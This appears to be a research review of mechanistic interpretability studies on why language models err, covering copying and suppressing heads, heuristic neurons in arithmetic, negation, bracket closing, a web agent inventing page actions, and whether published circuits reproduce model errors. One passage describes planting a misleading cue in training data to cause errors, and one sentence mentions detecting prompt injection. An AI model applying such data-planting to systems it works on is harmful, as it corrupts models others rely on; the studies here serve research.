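| Heads switched off | Rise in the context sentence's log-probability per token | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |
| Heads for each relation | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |

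The context lowered the intact models' accuracy by 16.8 points, and switching off the shared heads restored 3.8 of them. Almost completely removing the effect restored only 1.4, perhaps because it also damaged the ability to answer. Some of the errors probably didn't come from copying a wrong word. For example, the instruction-trained Gemma-2-9B fell from 81 to 53 percent when the context was its own earlier answer to the same question. There is therefore strong evidence that the heads are a cause of the raised probabilities, but much weaker evidence that they are the main cause of wrong answers.

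### Larger models copy some things more and others less

Liu and Chu found that the sentence-level effect generally shrank with model size. In the Qwen3 family, the rise for opinion statements shrank from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion, while the rise for false factual statements grew slightly.

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured single words in two older model families and found that the rise in a word's logit grew with model size for random words but shrank for false answers stated in the prompt, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich". In Cerebras-GPT, the rise for a random word grew from 0.82 to 1.97 between the models with 111 million and 13 billion parameters, while the rise for a false answer fell from 9.69 to 2.30. The Pythia models showed the same trends. The two Llama-2 models that Niu and colleagues tested also showed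 opposing trends. From 7 to 13 billion parameters, the rise for a random word grew from 1.9 to 3.9 logits, while the rise for a related word fell from 4.1 to 3.6.

The two studies report conflicting results for false statements, possibly because they measured different things. A log-probability cannot rise above zero. A larger model may already assign a fairly high probability to a true sentence and a low one to a false sentence, which leaves the prompt more room to raise the log-probability of the false sentence. That would produce the pattern Liu and Chu found even if the copying mechanism stayed the same.

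Larger models copy random words more, which is hard to explain if models copy because they lack capacity. It fits better with the view that larger models more thoroughly learn a simple, general rule to copy, and are also better at overriding it when the copied word conflicts with something else they have learned.

### Heads that hold copying back

Models also contain heads that work against copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analysed one in the eleventh of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. Given a text such as "All's fair in love and", the head works as follows.

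1. Earlier layers begin to predict "love", a word that the text already contains.
2. The head's QK circuit compares this prediction with the earlier words, and the head attends to "love".
3. Its OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" relatively more likely.

The weights support this description. For 96 percent of the vocabulary, a prediction of a token matched that same token better than any other. For 85 percent, attending to a token made it one of the ten tokens whose logits fell most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head did except these two operations, it kept 77 percent of its effect on the model's output probabilities over ordinary web text.

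Copy suppression is itself a general rule that can misfire. In the name task, the right answer ("Mary", not the repeated "John") is also a name that the model has to copy. The head pushes this name down too, though not enough to change the answer. Such heads also contribute to the recovery that can hide the effect of an ablation. When McDougall and colleagues switched off the three main heads that copy the name, the suppressing heads had less to suppress, and this effect in two of them accounted for 39 percent of the model's recovery.

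The evidence from other models is thinner. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs of them in Pythia. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) describes a disagreement over whether such heads specifically suppress false statements or suppress copying in general, including copying of true statements from the prompt. It cites experiments in which the GPT-2 small head suppressed copying in general. In a much larger model, Gemma 3 12B, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies five heads that help make the original answer less likely when the question contains a negation. Resetting these heads to their state without the negation moved the model's preference 21 percent of the way back, compared with 2 percent for random heads. These heads suppress an answer, but the experiment does not show that they do so because the model is about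 to copy it.

### Errors from weak suppression

If some heads promote a word and others suppress it, the same error can come from copying that is too strong or suppression that is too weak. Suppose the right word leads by 2 logits before either kind of head acts, and copying heads add 4 to a wrong word from the prompt. If suppressing heads subtract 3 from the wrong word, the right word still leads by 1. If they subtract only 1, the wrong word leads by 1, although the copying is equally strong in both cases.

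In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found a case of this during training. They tested Pythia models saved at different stages of training on the name task and checked which of the two names each model preferred. After 2,000 training steps, the model with 160 million parameters preferred the right name in only 32 percent of prompts, which is below chance, while its general ability to predict text was steadily improving. Nine further training runs of that model, with different random seeds or data order, showed the same dip.

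When accuracy was lowest, some heads were already copying the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the name these heads read, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name. The head that would later suppress the repeated name gave less than 1 percent of its attention to the name's second mention. A thousand steps later, as accuracy recovered, it gave that mention 85 percent.

Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the weights of this one head from the fully trained model into the early one. In the smallest of three models, the right name went from 0.75 logits behind to 0.85 ahead on average, and it scored higher in 69 percent of prompts. That share rose to 89 percent in the model with 410 million parameters and to 81 percent in the one with 1 billion. Across the three, the transplant closed 35 to 68 percent of the gap to the fully trained model. Averaging out the copying heads also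 helped, but less.

Weak suppression was therefore a cause of the error in these small models, and more training corrected it without extra parameters. *From Copying to Composition* (2026), which studies how models learn to use their prompts, reports a parallel result. The heads that favoured a copied answer had as large an effect after 168 billion tokens of training as after 1,049 billion, so they remained active when other parts of the model came to determine the answer.

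The searches for entrainment heads could not have detected a suppressor that is too weak, because they select heads whose removal makes the right answer more likely, and removing a weak suppressor would make it less likely. The success of switching off copying heads therefore doesn't show whether the model copied unusually strongly on the prompts it got wrong or failed to suppress an ordinary amount of copying.

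### Wrong answers copied from examples

Users often show a model a few solved examples before asking their question. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied what happens when those examples are wrong. Using 14 text-classification datasets, they swapped the labels in the prompt so that every example of one class carried the label of another. With up to 40 examples in the prompt, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, classified 66 percent of new items correctly after correct examples and 37 percent after wrong ones. On datasets with more than two labels, it chose the swapped label more often as the number of examples grew, so it was imitating the examples rather than guessing.

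The researchers then read off the answer the model would give if it stopped at each layer. Up to about the middle of GPT-J, accuracy was similar with right and wrong examples. After that, it kept rising with right examples and fell with wrong ones. With wrong examples, stopping after layer 16 gave 48 percent accuracy, 10 points higher than running the whole model. Switching off only the late attention heads helped almost as much, while switching off the late feed-forward layers gave almost no benefit.

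Halawi and colleagues looked for attention heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples of the same class as the new item. They selected five using a toy dataset in which, for instance, vegetables were labeled "sport". These heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right one's. Switching them off narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect examples by an average of 39 percent over the 14 datasets, with little loss of accuracy when the examples were correct. Switching off random heads made almost no difference.

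This locates a substantial part of the error in GPT-J, but the pattern was weaker in other models. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, switching off the late heads did not help. Halawi and colleagues report that Belrose and colleagues later found the same late loss of accuracy in further models. Belrose and colleagues also built on the idea to detect prompt injection, in which text supplied to a model contains instructions meant to hijack it.

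Following the examples also may not always be an error. A user who labels vegetables "sport" 40 times may want the model to do the same. The heads apply the same rule to mistaken examples and deliberate new conventions, and the prompt may not contain enough information to tell them apart.

### When a repeated word is a good bet

McDougall and colleagues speculate that suppressing heads form because most English words, once they appear in a text, are more likely to appear again. For example, a story that mentions Abuja is more likely than other stories to mention it again. Early layers could then learn to copy such words naively, and later heads could learn to correct the resulting errors.

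Raising a stray word's probability can lower the average training loss even if the word rarely comes next. In the experiment with random words, the stray word's probability rose from 0.034 to 0.35 percent. If that word does come next, the increase lowers the loss by about 2.3. If it does not, the loss rises by only 0.003, because the other words have lost about 0.3 percent of their probability. The increase therefore lowers the average loss if the word comes next at more than about 1 in 730 positions, a rate that a name in a news story can easily exceed. This calculation applies average figures to a single prompt and ignores any other disruption from the stray word.

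The entrainment experiments mainly measure the harm from copying, because the distracting word in their prompts is never the right answer. Zheng and Shi counted only prompts in which the distracting statement reduced the right answer's lead by at least 0.5 logits, and they acknowledge that this leaves out cases where context helps. Most of the checks for side effects also barely test useful copying, because the answer in the arithmetic, spelling and translation exercises that Niu and colleagues used is usually a word that the prompt does not contain. A better check would be to ask the model for a name or a figure from a supplied document. Zheng and Shi, however, included simple tasks in which the prompt defines a mapping, and they report no notable damage from switching off the shared heads.

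McDougall and colleagues come closer to weighing benefit against harm, since they used ordinary web text. Removing the suppressing head from GPT-2 small made the model's predictions worse on average, so the earlier layers were copying more strongly than the text justified. But those layers trained alongside the suppressing head and may copy so much only because it corrects them, so the result doesn't show that they would copy too much if trained without it.

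## Wrong answers from competing rules of thumb

Copying heads and suppressing heads push a word's logit in opposite directions, and the model's answer depends on the sum. Several studies describe whole tasks this way, such as subtracting numbers or closing brackets. In their account, many components each apply a partial rule and raise the logits of the answers that fit it, instead of the model following a single procedure. An error occurs when unreliable rules add more to a wrong answer's logit than reliable rules add to the right answer's.

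The made-up tally below uses the prompt "226 − 68 =". The right answer is 158, and someone who forgets to borrow gets 168.

| Rule | Added to 158 | Added to 168 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The result ends in 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The result is in the 150s | 2.0 | 0 |
| A number in the 220s minus one in the 60s is in the 160s | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 5.5 | 5.0 |

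The last rule holds for 55 of the 100 subtractions it covers, but it is wrong here. 158 still has the highest logit, by 0.5. If the third rule were active at only half its strength, the logit for 158 would drop to 4.5 and the model would answer 168, even though no rule is missing. Either doubling the weakened rule or silencing the last rule would correct the answer, so, as with copying and suppressing heads, a successful repair does not show which rule caused the error.

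### Closing parentheses

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to complete lines of code such as "print(str(str(454", which needs three closing parentheses. Their tokenizers have a separate token for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the models had to choose among four tokens. All the models were almost always right when the line needed one or two parentheses.

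| Model | Accuracy with three | Accuracy with four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

GPT-2 XL is the largest GPT-2 model and did worst with three, so a shortage of capacity is an unlikely explanation.

To tell reliable components from faulty ones, the researchers calculated how much each attention head and neuron contributed directly to the four logits. They counted a component as reliable if it favoured the right token in at least 70 percent of prompts on at least two of the four tasks. Most components that reached 70 percent did so on only one task. A head that favoured ")))" on every prompt would do the same. One of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads was right almost every time on all four tasks, while the whole model averaged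 96 percent. Components that regularly promoted the right token tended to promote wrong ones too.

This lack of selectivity in neurons follows partly from the factored form. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern, so changing its activity can strengthen or reverse the pattern but cannot otherwise reorder the four tokens. Only the tokens at the two ends of the pattern can come first, and no neuron in any of the models was accurate on more than two tasks. One CodeLlama neuron promotes ")" when its activity is negative. When its activity is positive, it promotes "))))" and necessarily ")))" too, much as a head that promotes "keep in mind" also promotes "keep at mind".

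Rai and colleagues then ranked the components by reliability and multiplied the output of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0 to about 100 percent on both of the harder tasks. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100 percent on all tasks, except GPT-2 Small on the task with four parentheses. The researchers could not explain this exception. Strengthening 20 heads did little harm to general programming ability. CodeLlama's score on the HumanEval benchmark fell by less than a point, and Llama2's rose from 11.6 to 17.1 percent.

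The models therefore contained components that favoured the right answer, but these had too little influence. The researchers strengthened the reliable heads but did not silence the unreliable ones, so the experiment does not establish that faulty components caused the errors. In Pythia, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100 percent, so neither result shows where the errors came from. The test was also easy to pass in one respect, because the prompts within each task differed only in a three-digit number. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may exaggerate the method's effectiveness.

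The same method helped much less on arithmetic. It raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14 to 35 percent, but Llama3-8b gained at most 6 points on any operation, and GPT-2 XL still got every addition problem wrong.

### A bag of heuristics for arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues give the most detailed account of such rules in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the later half of the model produce the answer. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 percent) were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

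The researchers recorded when each of these neurons was active across many pairs of numbers and compared this activity with a list of simple patterns. One neuron, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91 percent matched at least one pattern. Silencing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the prompts that fitted it by an average of 29 percentage points, from a starting accuracy of 95 percent, and had less effect on other prompts. The model still answered most prompts correctly because neurons for several other patterns also contributed to the right answer.

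To find out why the model fails, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that it answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong matched slightly more heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the right answer's logit. This fits the case in the tally where a reliable rule is too weak. The comparison reveals little about unreliable rules, because the researchers added up the support for the right answer but not for the wrong number the model gave instead. They also selected the neurons using only correctly answered prompts, which could leave out components that matter mainly when the model errs.

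These rules save capacity compared with memorising. About 500,000 pairs of whole numbers have a sum of 1,000 or less, so storing each sum in a separate neuron would take roughly as many neurons as Llama3-8B has. But the column addition that children learn takes far less storage and never fails, so saving capacity alone cannot explain why the model uses rules of thumb. One obstacle to learning column addition may be the tokenizer, which turns each number up to 1,000 into a single token, so the model does not receive the digits separately. Training history may be another. In Pythia-6.9B, rules of thumb already accounted for most of the arithmetic at step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest saved stage at which the model did arithmetic well. The model then gradually added more of them, and Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of a different method at any stage.

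### Sums that a model can do but not check

A reliable component can also fail to influence an answer because its result comes too late. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters whether short solutions were valid. All four could add the numbers involved without error. They could often spot a contradiction such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", but all had great difficulty when the wrong number appeared twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Qwen-2.5-1.5B correctly judged both such a solution and its error-free counterpart in only 12 percent of pairs.

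The researchers traced the judgement to what they call consistency heads, which attend from one number to the other when their digits match. Matching digits usually indicate a sound solution, but the digits also match when a mistake is repeated. When the researchers gave six of these heads the values from a solution with a single wrong number, Qwen detected many more of the repeated errors.

The consistency heads are in the lower and middle layers, but the correct sum can be read from the model's internal state only in the higher layers. A head can attend only to information that earlier positions held before the head's own layer, so a middle-layer head can't use a sum completed in a higher layer. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by taking Qwen's state at layer 22, which contains the sum, and adding it to the state at layer 1 of the next position. Accuracy on repeated errors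 rose by around 81 points.

This is strong evidence that the model has the information it needs but fails to use it in time, so the error comes from the order of the computation rather than a shortage of storage. The experiments covered only small models adding two single-digit numbers, and larger models may check sums in other ways.

### Negation

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports reliable and unreliable components at different depths of the same model. The researchers tested six models of about 7 billion parameters on 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair might be "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and the other would replace "not" with "indeed". Between two answers, such as "dog" and "frog", the models gave the higher logit to the right one for 92 to 97 percent of the prompts without negation but only 45 to 58 percent of the negated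 ones, where guessing would give 50.

The word "not" moved the models' logits towards the right answer in at least 95 percent of pairs, but often too little to change the answer. For example, if "frog" leads by 4 logits after "indeed" and by 1 after "not", its lead has shrunk, but the model still gives the wrong answer.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention in later layers was promoting words associated with "amphibian" regardless of the negation. From a chosen layer onwards, they let each position attend only to itself and the first token, which carries no useful information. The table shows the result for the best starting layer in each model. Its last column gives the accuracy of the unaltered models when the researchers averaged the logits of several right and several wrong answers instead of using one of each.

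| Model | Accuracy on negated prompts | With late attention removed | Unaltered, several answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 55.7% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% | 52.8% |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 60.8% |

Removing late attention reduced the number of errors by 18 to 38 percent, and accuracy on plain prompts stayed close to normal. Late attention therefore causes some of the errors, most clearly in Llama and Mistral. For the two Qwen models, changing the scoring method made almost as much difference as removing late attention. The measured reductions are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same prompts they tested on. About a third of the answers remained wrong in every model, so the shortcut does not explain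 all the errors.

A finer search in Llama-3.1-8B separated the two influences by layer. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed attention around layer 14 and rose when they removed it around layer 17. The layers around 14 often promoted words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". They also lowered the logits of words that fit the phrase without "not", but less often.

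Zhou and colleagues conclude that low accuracy can hide a more capable mechanism, so fully auditing a model's abilities requires looking inside it. But their evidence for the hidden ability came from comparing output logits on the two versions of each prompt, which an outside tester with access to those logits could also do. They did need to look inside the model to find the layers responsible and to weaken the shortcut.

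In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a misleading cue in a model's training data, so they knew the cause of the resulting errors. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and in about 0.3 percent of the training reviews they inserted an actor's name that always appeared with the same label. Inserting a name tied to the negative label into positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84 to 54 percent. The researchers traced the effect to a few attention heads in late layers, which attended to the name and directly promoted its label. They then took reviews with a neutral name and replaced only the signals along this route with those produced by the negative name. This reproduced 57 percent of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews, and the rest of the effect passed through other components.

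### Habits from early training

The shortcuts in the negation study may have formed early in training. Zhou and colleagues tested OLMo-2 at different stages and found that accuracy on negated prompts first fell steeply, then recovered and levelled off. They suggest that the shortcut heads formed during the fall. But accuracy could also have fallen simply because the model was learning more facts, since a model that ignores "not" gets a negated prompt wrong whenever it would get the plain one right. Examining the heads at each stage could show whether the same ones caused the errors throughout.

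Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, looked for grammatical errors that appear early in training and persist. They trained a version of Meta's OPT model on 100 million words and tested it at intervals on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 categories of sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and the model should assign the grammatical one a higher probability.

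| Average preference early in training | Average preference late in training | Number of categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 34 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 |

They think the model first learns which words tend to follow which, and gets stuck when the ungrammatical sentence contains the more common word pair. "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, but in a large collection of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. To detect the error, the model has to connect "about" with the missing object at the end of the sentence, a longer-range dependency that is harder for such networks to learn.

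The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Manna and colleagues set aside 10 of the 24 lasting errors because the two kinds of sentence barely differed in probability or were poorly matched. They judged that word pairs favoured the wrong sentence in 12 of the other 14, and the right sentence in all 30 of the usable categories that the model got right from the start. However, they judged by inspection, knowing how the model had behaved, and had not yet built a word-pair model to check their judgements.

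Some of the errors might also have disappeared with more training. The model had corrected one of the 24 categories by the end of training, and it was less accurate overall than every system the researchers compared it with, including one that only counts sequences of up to five words. Early preferences usually lasted through this training run, but the results don't show that a model cannot later unlearn them.

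### A web agent that invents page elements

All these experiments used short prompts with one or two known right answers. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applied similar methods to a more realistic system. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carried out tasks on live websites, such as finding a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's site. At each step, the model received a summary of the page and a list of possible actions, and was told to choose only from the list. In the CarMax task, it tried to type into a search field that was not on the list instead of clicking on "Shop", which was. Across 300 attempts, 32.6 percent of the model's 2,071 actions were not on the list.

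The invented actions often seem to come from a rule of thumb. In the later layers, the model's internal state typically pointed to words such as "Search", "Find" or "Explore". Many websites have an element with one of these names, so the guess is reasonable in general but wrong for the page in question.

The researchers could not trace this habit to particular components. Others had attributed some false statements to feed-forward layers that outweigh attention heads, so Aghzal and colleagues strengthened attention heads and weakened feed-forward layers in many combinations. The best combination corrected 8.9 percent of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4 percent of the valid ones. Amplifying single feed-forward layers did produce invalid actions, but some were strings of meaningless characters rather than plausible names of missing elements. Those strings are a different kind of error,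 so they give little information about the original one.

Aghzal and colleagues also could not use the usual comparison between two nearly identical prompts. They tried to create pairs by removing the model's chosen action from the list, but the model then invented an action in only 38 percent of cases. One step later, the two runs chose the same action only 28 percent of the time and were often on different pages. The source of the information also varied, because in about half of the valid steps the model had already used the same element and could recover its name from the history when the researchers corrupted the list.

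Treating the internal state as a whole worked better. A simple classifier that read the state at layer 18, before the model had written anything, scored a random invented action above a random valid one 80 percent of the time. The researchers then used a classifier trained on the state just before the model named the element to find the direction that separates invented actions from valid ones. Pushing the state along this direction corrected 85 percent of the invented actions and spoiled 7 percent of the valid ones. At the observed error rate, that would reduce invented actions from about 33 percent of all actions to about 10 percent.

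This result shows where the error can be changed, but not which rules or components produce it. The direction's effect also depended on how the prompt was written. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in the data format JSON, the same push corrected only 58 percent of the invented actions. Judging from the percentages, they tested only 41 invented actions in the original format and 31 in the new one, so the size of the decline is uncertain. An action also counted as corrected if it appeared on the list, whether or not it helped with the task.

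A program outside the model can catch every invented action by comparing each proposed action with the list, because the researchers defined invented actions as those not on the list. It can then prompt the model to choose again. The classifier's advantage is that it gives a warning before the model has written the action. Aghzal and colleagues did not test whether a predictor using only the task, the page and the earlier actions could give the same early warning.

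## Whether published circuits reproduce a model's errors

Most of the experiments on competing rules changed one part of a model while the rest kept running. A stricter test runs only the components proposed as the explanation and checks whether they give the same wrong answer as the full model. Zhang and colleagues tested several circuits this way, and many reproduced a model's right answers well but failed to reproduce most of its errors.

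### Scoring a circuit against the model's own answer

The test uses a fixed list of allowed answers for each prompt, such as two names or the letters of a multiple-choice question. The model and the circuit each choose the allowed answer to which they assign the highest logit. Correct agreement is the share of prompts the model answers correctly on which the circuit makes the same choice. Error agreement is the share of prompts the model answers incorrectly on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

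Suppose a model answers 990 of 1,000 prompts correctly, and a circuit gives the same answer as the model on 985 of those 990 and on 2 of the 10 errors. The circuit's correct agreement is 99.5 percent and its error agreement is 20 percent. It matches the model on 98.7 percent of all prompts, but a program that always answered correctly would match the model on 99 percent and reproduce none of its errors.

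Average faithfulness hides the gap in the same way. If the full model favors the wrong answer by 0.5 logits on each of its 10 errors, and the circuit favors the right answer by 0.5 logits on those prompts, the right answer's average lead over all 1,000 prompts rises by only 0.01 logits. The two usual scores in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, also have this weakness. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), one score measures whether a circuit contains components that improve performance, and the other measures whether it favors the correct answer as strongly as the full model does.

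### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe a 26-head circuit that picks out the recipient in GPT-2 small. If a prompt says that Mary and John went to a store and continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be the indirect object, "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 prompts, with an average lead of 3.56. Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the logits, and its main heads work in three steps.

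1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. Some look for the name itself, and others are induction heads.
2. At the last word, four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) read this record and pass on a signal that steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The circuit also contains two heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to. One of them is the copy-suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues later analysed. Another eight heads are backups that can take over from the name movers.

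When Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads with average values, the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's average lead. They acknowledged that the circuit was incomplete. Removing the same heads from a complete circuit and from the full model should have similar effects, but they found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09 logits. They also did not examine the keys used by the name movers, which choose a name by comparing a query from the last word with a key from each earlier word. They assumed that the correct name's key held little information about the task because the name comes early in the prompt.

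"Interpretability in the Wild" uses its circuit to construct prompts on which the model fails. The model relies on detecting the repeated name, so the paper repeats the correct name as well, by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one about the gift. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. The paper notes that someone without the circuit could also have found such prompts with enough effort.

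### Right answers kept, wrong answers lost

Zhang and colleagues tested this circuit and three others that automatic methods had found for the same task. ACDC tests the connections between components one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output probabilities. EAP-IG estimates the importance of each connection from gradients. Edge Pruning learns a switch for each connection. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 ordinary prompts. The table shows how each circuit performed with everything outside it replaced by average values.

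| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

A faithfulness above 1 means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does on average.

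Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the model's errors. All four circuits reproduced fewer than half, so they were not just noisy copies of the model. They tended to choose the right name where the model chose the wrong one. The three automatic methods were designed to match the model's full output probabilities, including on prompts it got wrong, so a search for right answers does not explain why their circuits did this.

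The gap was less consistent on other tasks. In the docstring task, a four-layer model without feed-forward layers reads the start of a Python function and must name the argument that the docstring should describe next. The model chose the wrong name from 14 options on 35 percent of prompts.

| Docstring circuit | Values outside the circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
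| Found by hand, 8 heads | Averages | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Found by hand, 8 heads | From other prompts | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| EAP-IG, 500 connections | Averages | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| EAP-IG, 500 connections | From other prompts | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| EAP-IG, 500 connections | Trained constants | 89.9% | 60.0% |

The eight-head circuit has a smaller gap in its second row mainly because it reproduced fewer of the model's right answers. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), who described this circuit in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, estimated that it recovers at most half of the model's performance. The EAP-IG circuit reproduced errors slightly better than right answers when averages replaced the rest of the model. When constants trained to keep the circuit's output close to the model's were used instead, it reproduced right answers better than errors, by 30 points.

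Results were also mixed on multiple-choice science questions from MIB. On the harder of two question sets, a circuit with 1 percent of Gemma-2 2B's connections matched 80.3 percent of the model's right answers and 54.4 percent of its wrong ones.

### Rare errors and narrow margins

The scarcity of errors in the search data may partly explain why the circuits miss them, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because 38 percent of the examples used to find the Gemma circuit were errors. On the name task, where correct answers outnumber errors by more than 100 to 1, Zhang and colleagues had ACDC give errors half of the total weight. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3 to 37.0 percent on errors but fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent on correct answers. At that ratio, the change would lose about 30 matches for every one it gained on ordinary prompts.

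Another possible explanation is that models tend to make errors on close decisions, which any small disturbance can reverse. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer that the model had chosen by a margin within 0.1 logits of the error's. On the name task, this made little difference to the results for the 26-head circuit, which still matched 94.9 percent of the right answers and 14.8 percent of the errors. The circuit therefore chose the right name nearly as often on prompts that the model narrowly got wrong (85 percent) as on those it narrowly got right (95 percent).

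On the multiple-choice questions, narrow margins explained more of the gap between right answers and errors. On the harder set, a circuit with 2 percent of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 80.0 percent of all right answers, but only 46.7 percent of the right answers with margins similar to those of the errors. It reproduced 54.9 percent of the errors, so it did poorly on close decisions in general. For Gemma-2 2B on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at three circuit sizes after right answers and errors were matched by margin.

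### Restoring the omitted heads

To find out what the 26-head circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add back. A head can do different things at different words, so they treated each combination of a head and a position in the sentence as a separate candidate, which gave 3,574 possible additions. The search rewarded error agreement and penalised size and any large loss of correct agreement. They then removed additions that made little difference, which left 63, and tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong.

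Error agreement rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while correct agreement fell from 99.34 to 98.93 percent. The circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its right answers. Random additions of the same kind raised error agreement to between 17 and 41 percent, with a median of 29, so adding almost anything would have produced a modest part of the gain. Shifting the original circuit's logits towards the repeated name until it lost as many right answers raised error agreement to only 20 percent.

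The repair also held up reasonably well under other conditions. When the researchers used values from other prompts instead of averages, it raised error agreement from 40.9 to 60.9 percent and correct agreement from 91.4 to 97.7 percent. On a further 5,200 prompts, it lowered correct agreement by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5-point limit the researchers had set for the search. The repair also makes the explanation less compact, since it enlarges the circuit from 26 combinations of head and position to 89.

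### Two routes to the wrong name

Zhang and colleagues traced how the additions produced the 137 newly reproduced errors and found two routes. One begins with the object in the sentence. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small ranks "Courtney" above "Sara". Some of the added heads carry information about "bone", which changes the input to the S-inhibition heads at the second "Courtney". The S-inhibition heads then steer the name movers away from "Courtney" less effectively, and the name movers copy the wrong name.

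The researchers tested this route in three ways.

- They inserted only the change in the S-inhibition signal into the original 26-head circuit. It then gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.
- In the enlarged circuit, they replaced the information that the added heads had taken from the object with what the heads would have taken from "snack". This restored the right name on 107 prompts.
- They repeated the replacement while holding the S-inhibition signal fixed, and 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. The object therefore acts largely through this signal, but not only through it.

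The other route begins at the correct name. Five heads in the first layer, followed by feed-forward layers, alter how the model encodes that name and therefore its key. The name movers then retrieve the name less, and the heads that lower its logit retrieve it more. Inserting the altered keys at the correct name made the original circuit give the wrong name on 35 of the 137 prompts. Inserting them only at the repeated name, or only at the remaining positions, caused no errors. Wang and colleagues had assumed that these keys hold little information about the task. Since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137, at least 18 errors could arise by either route.

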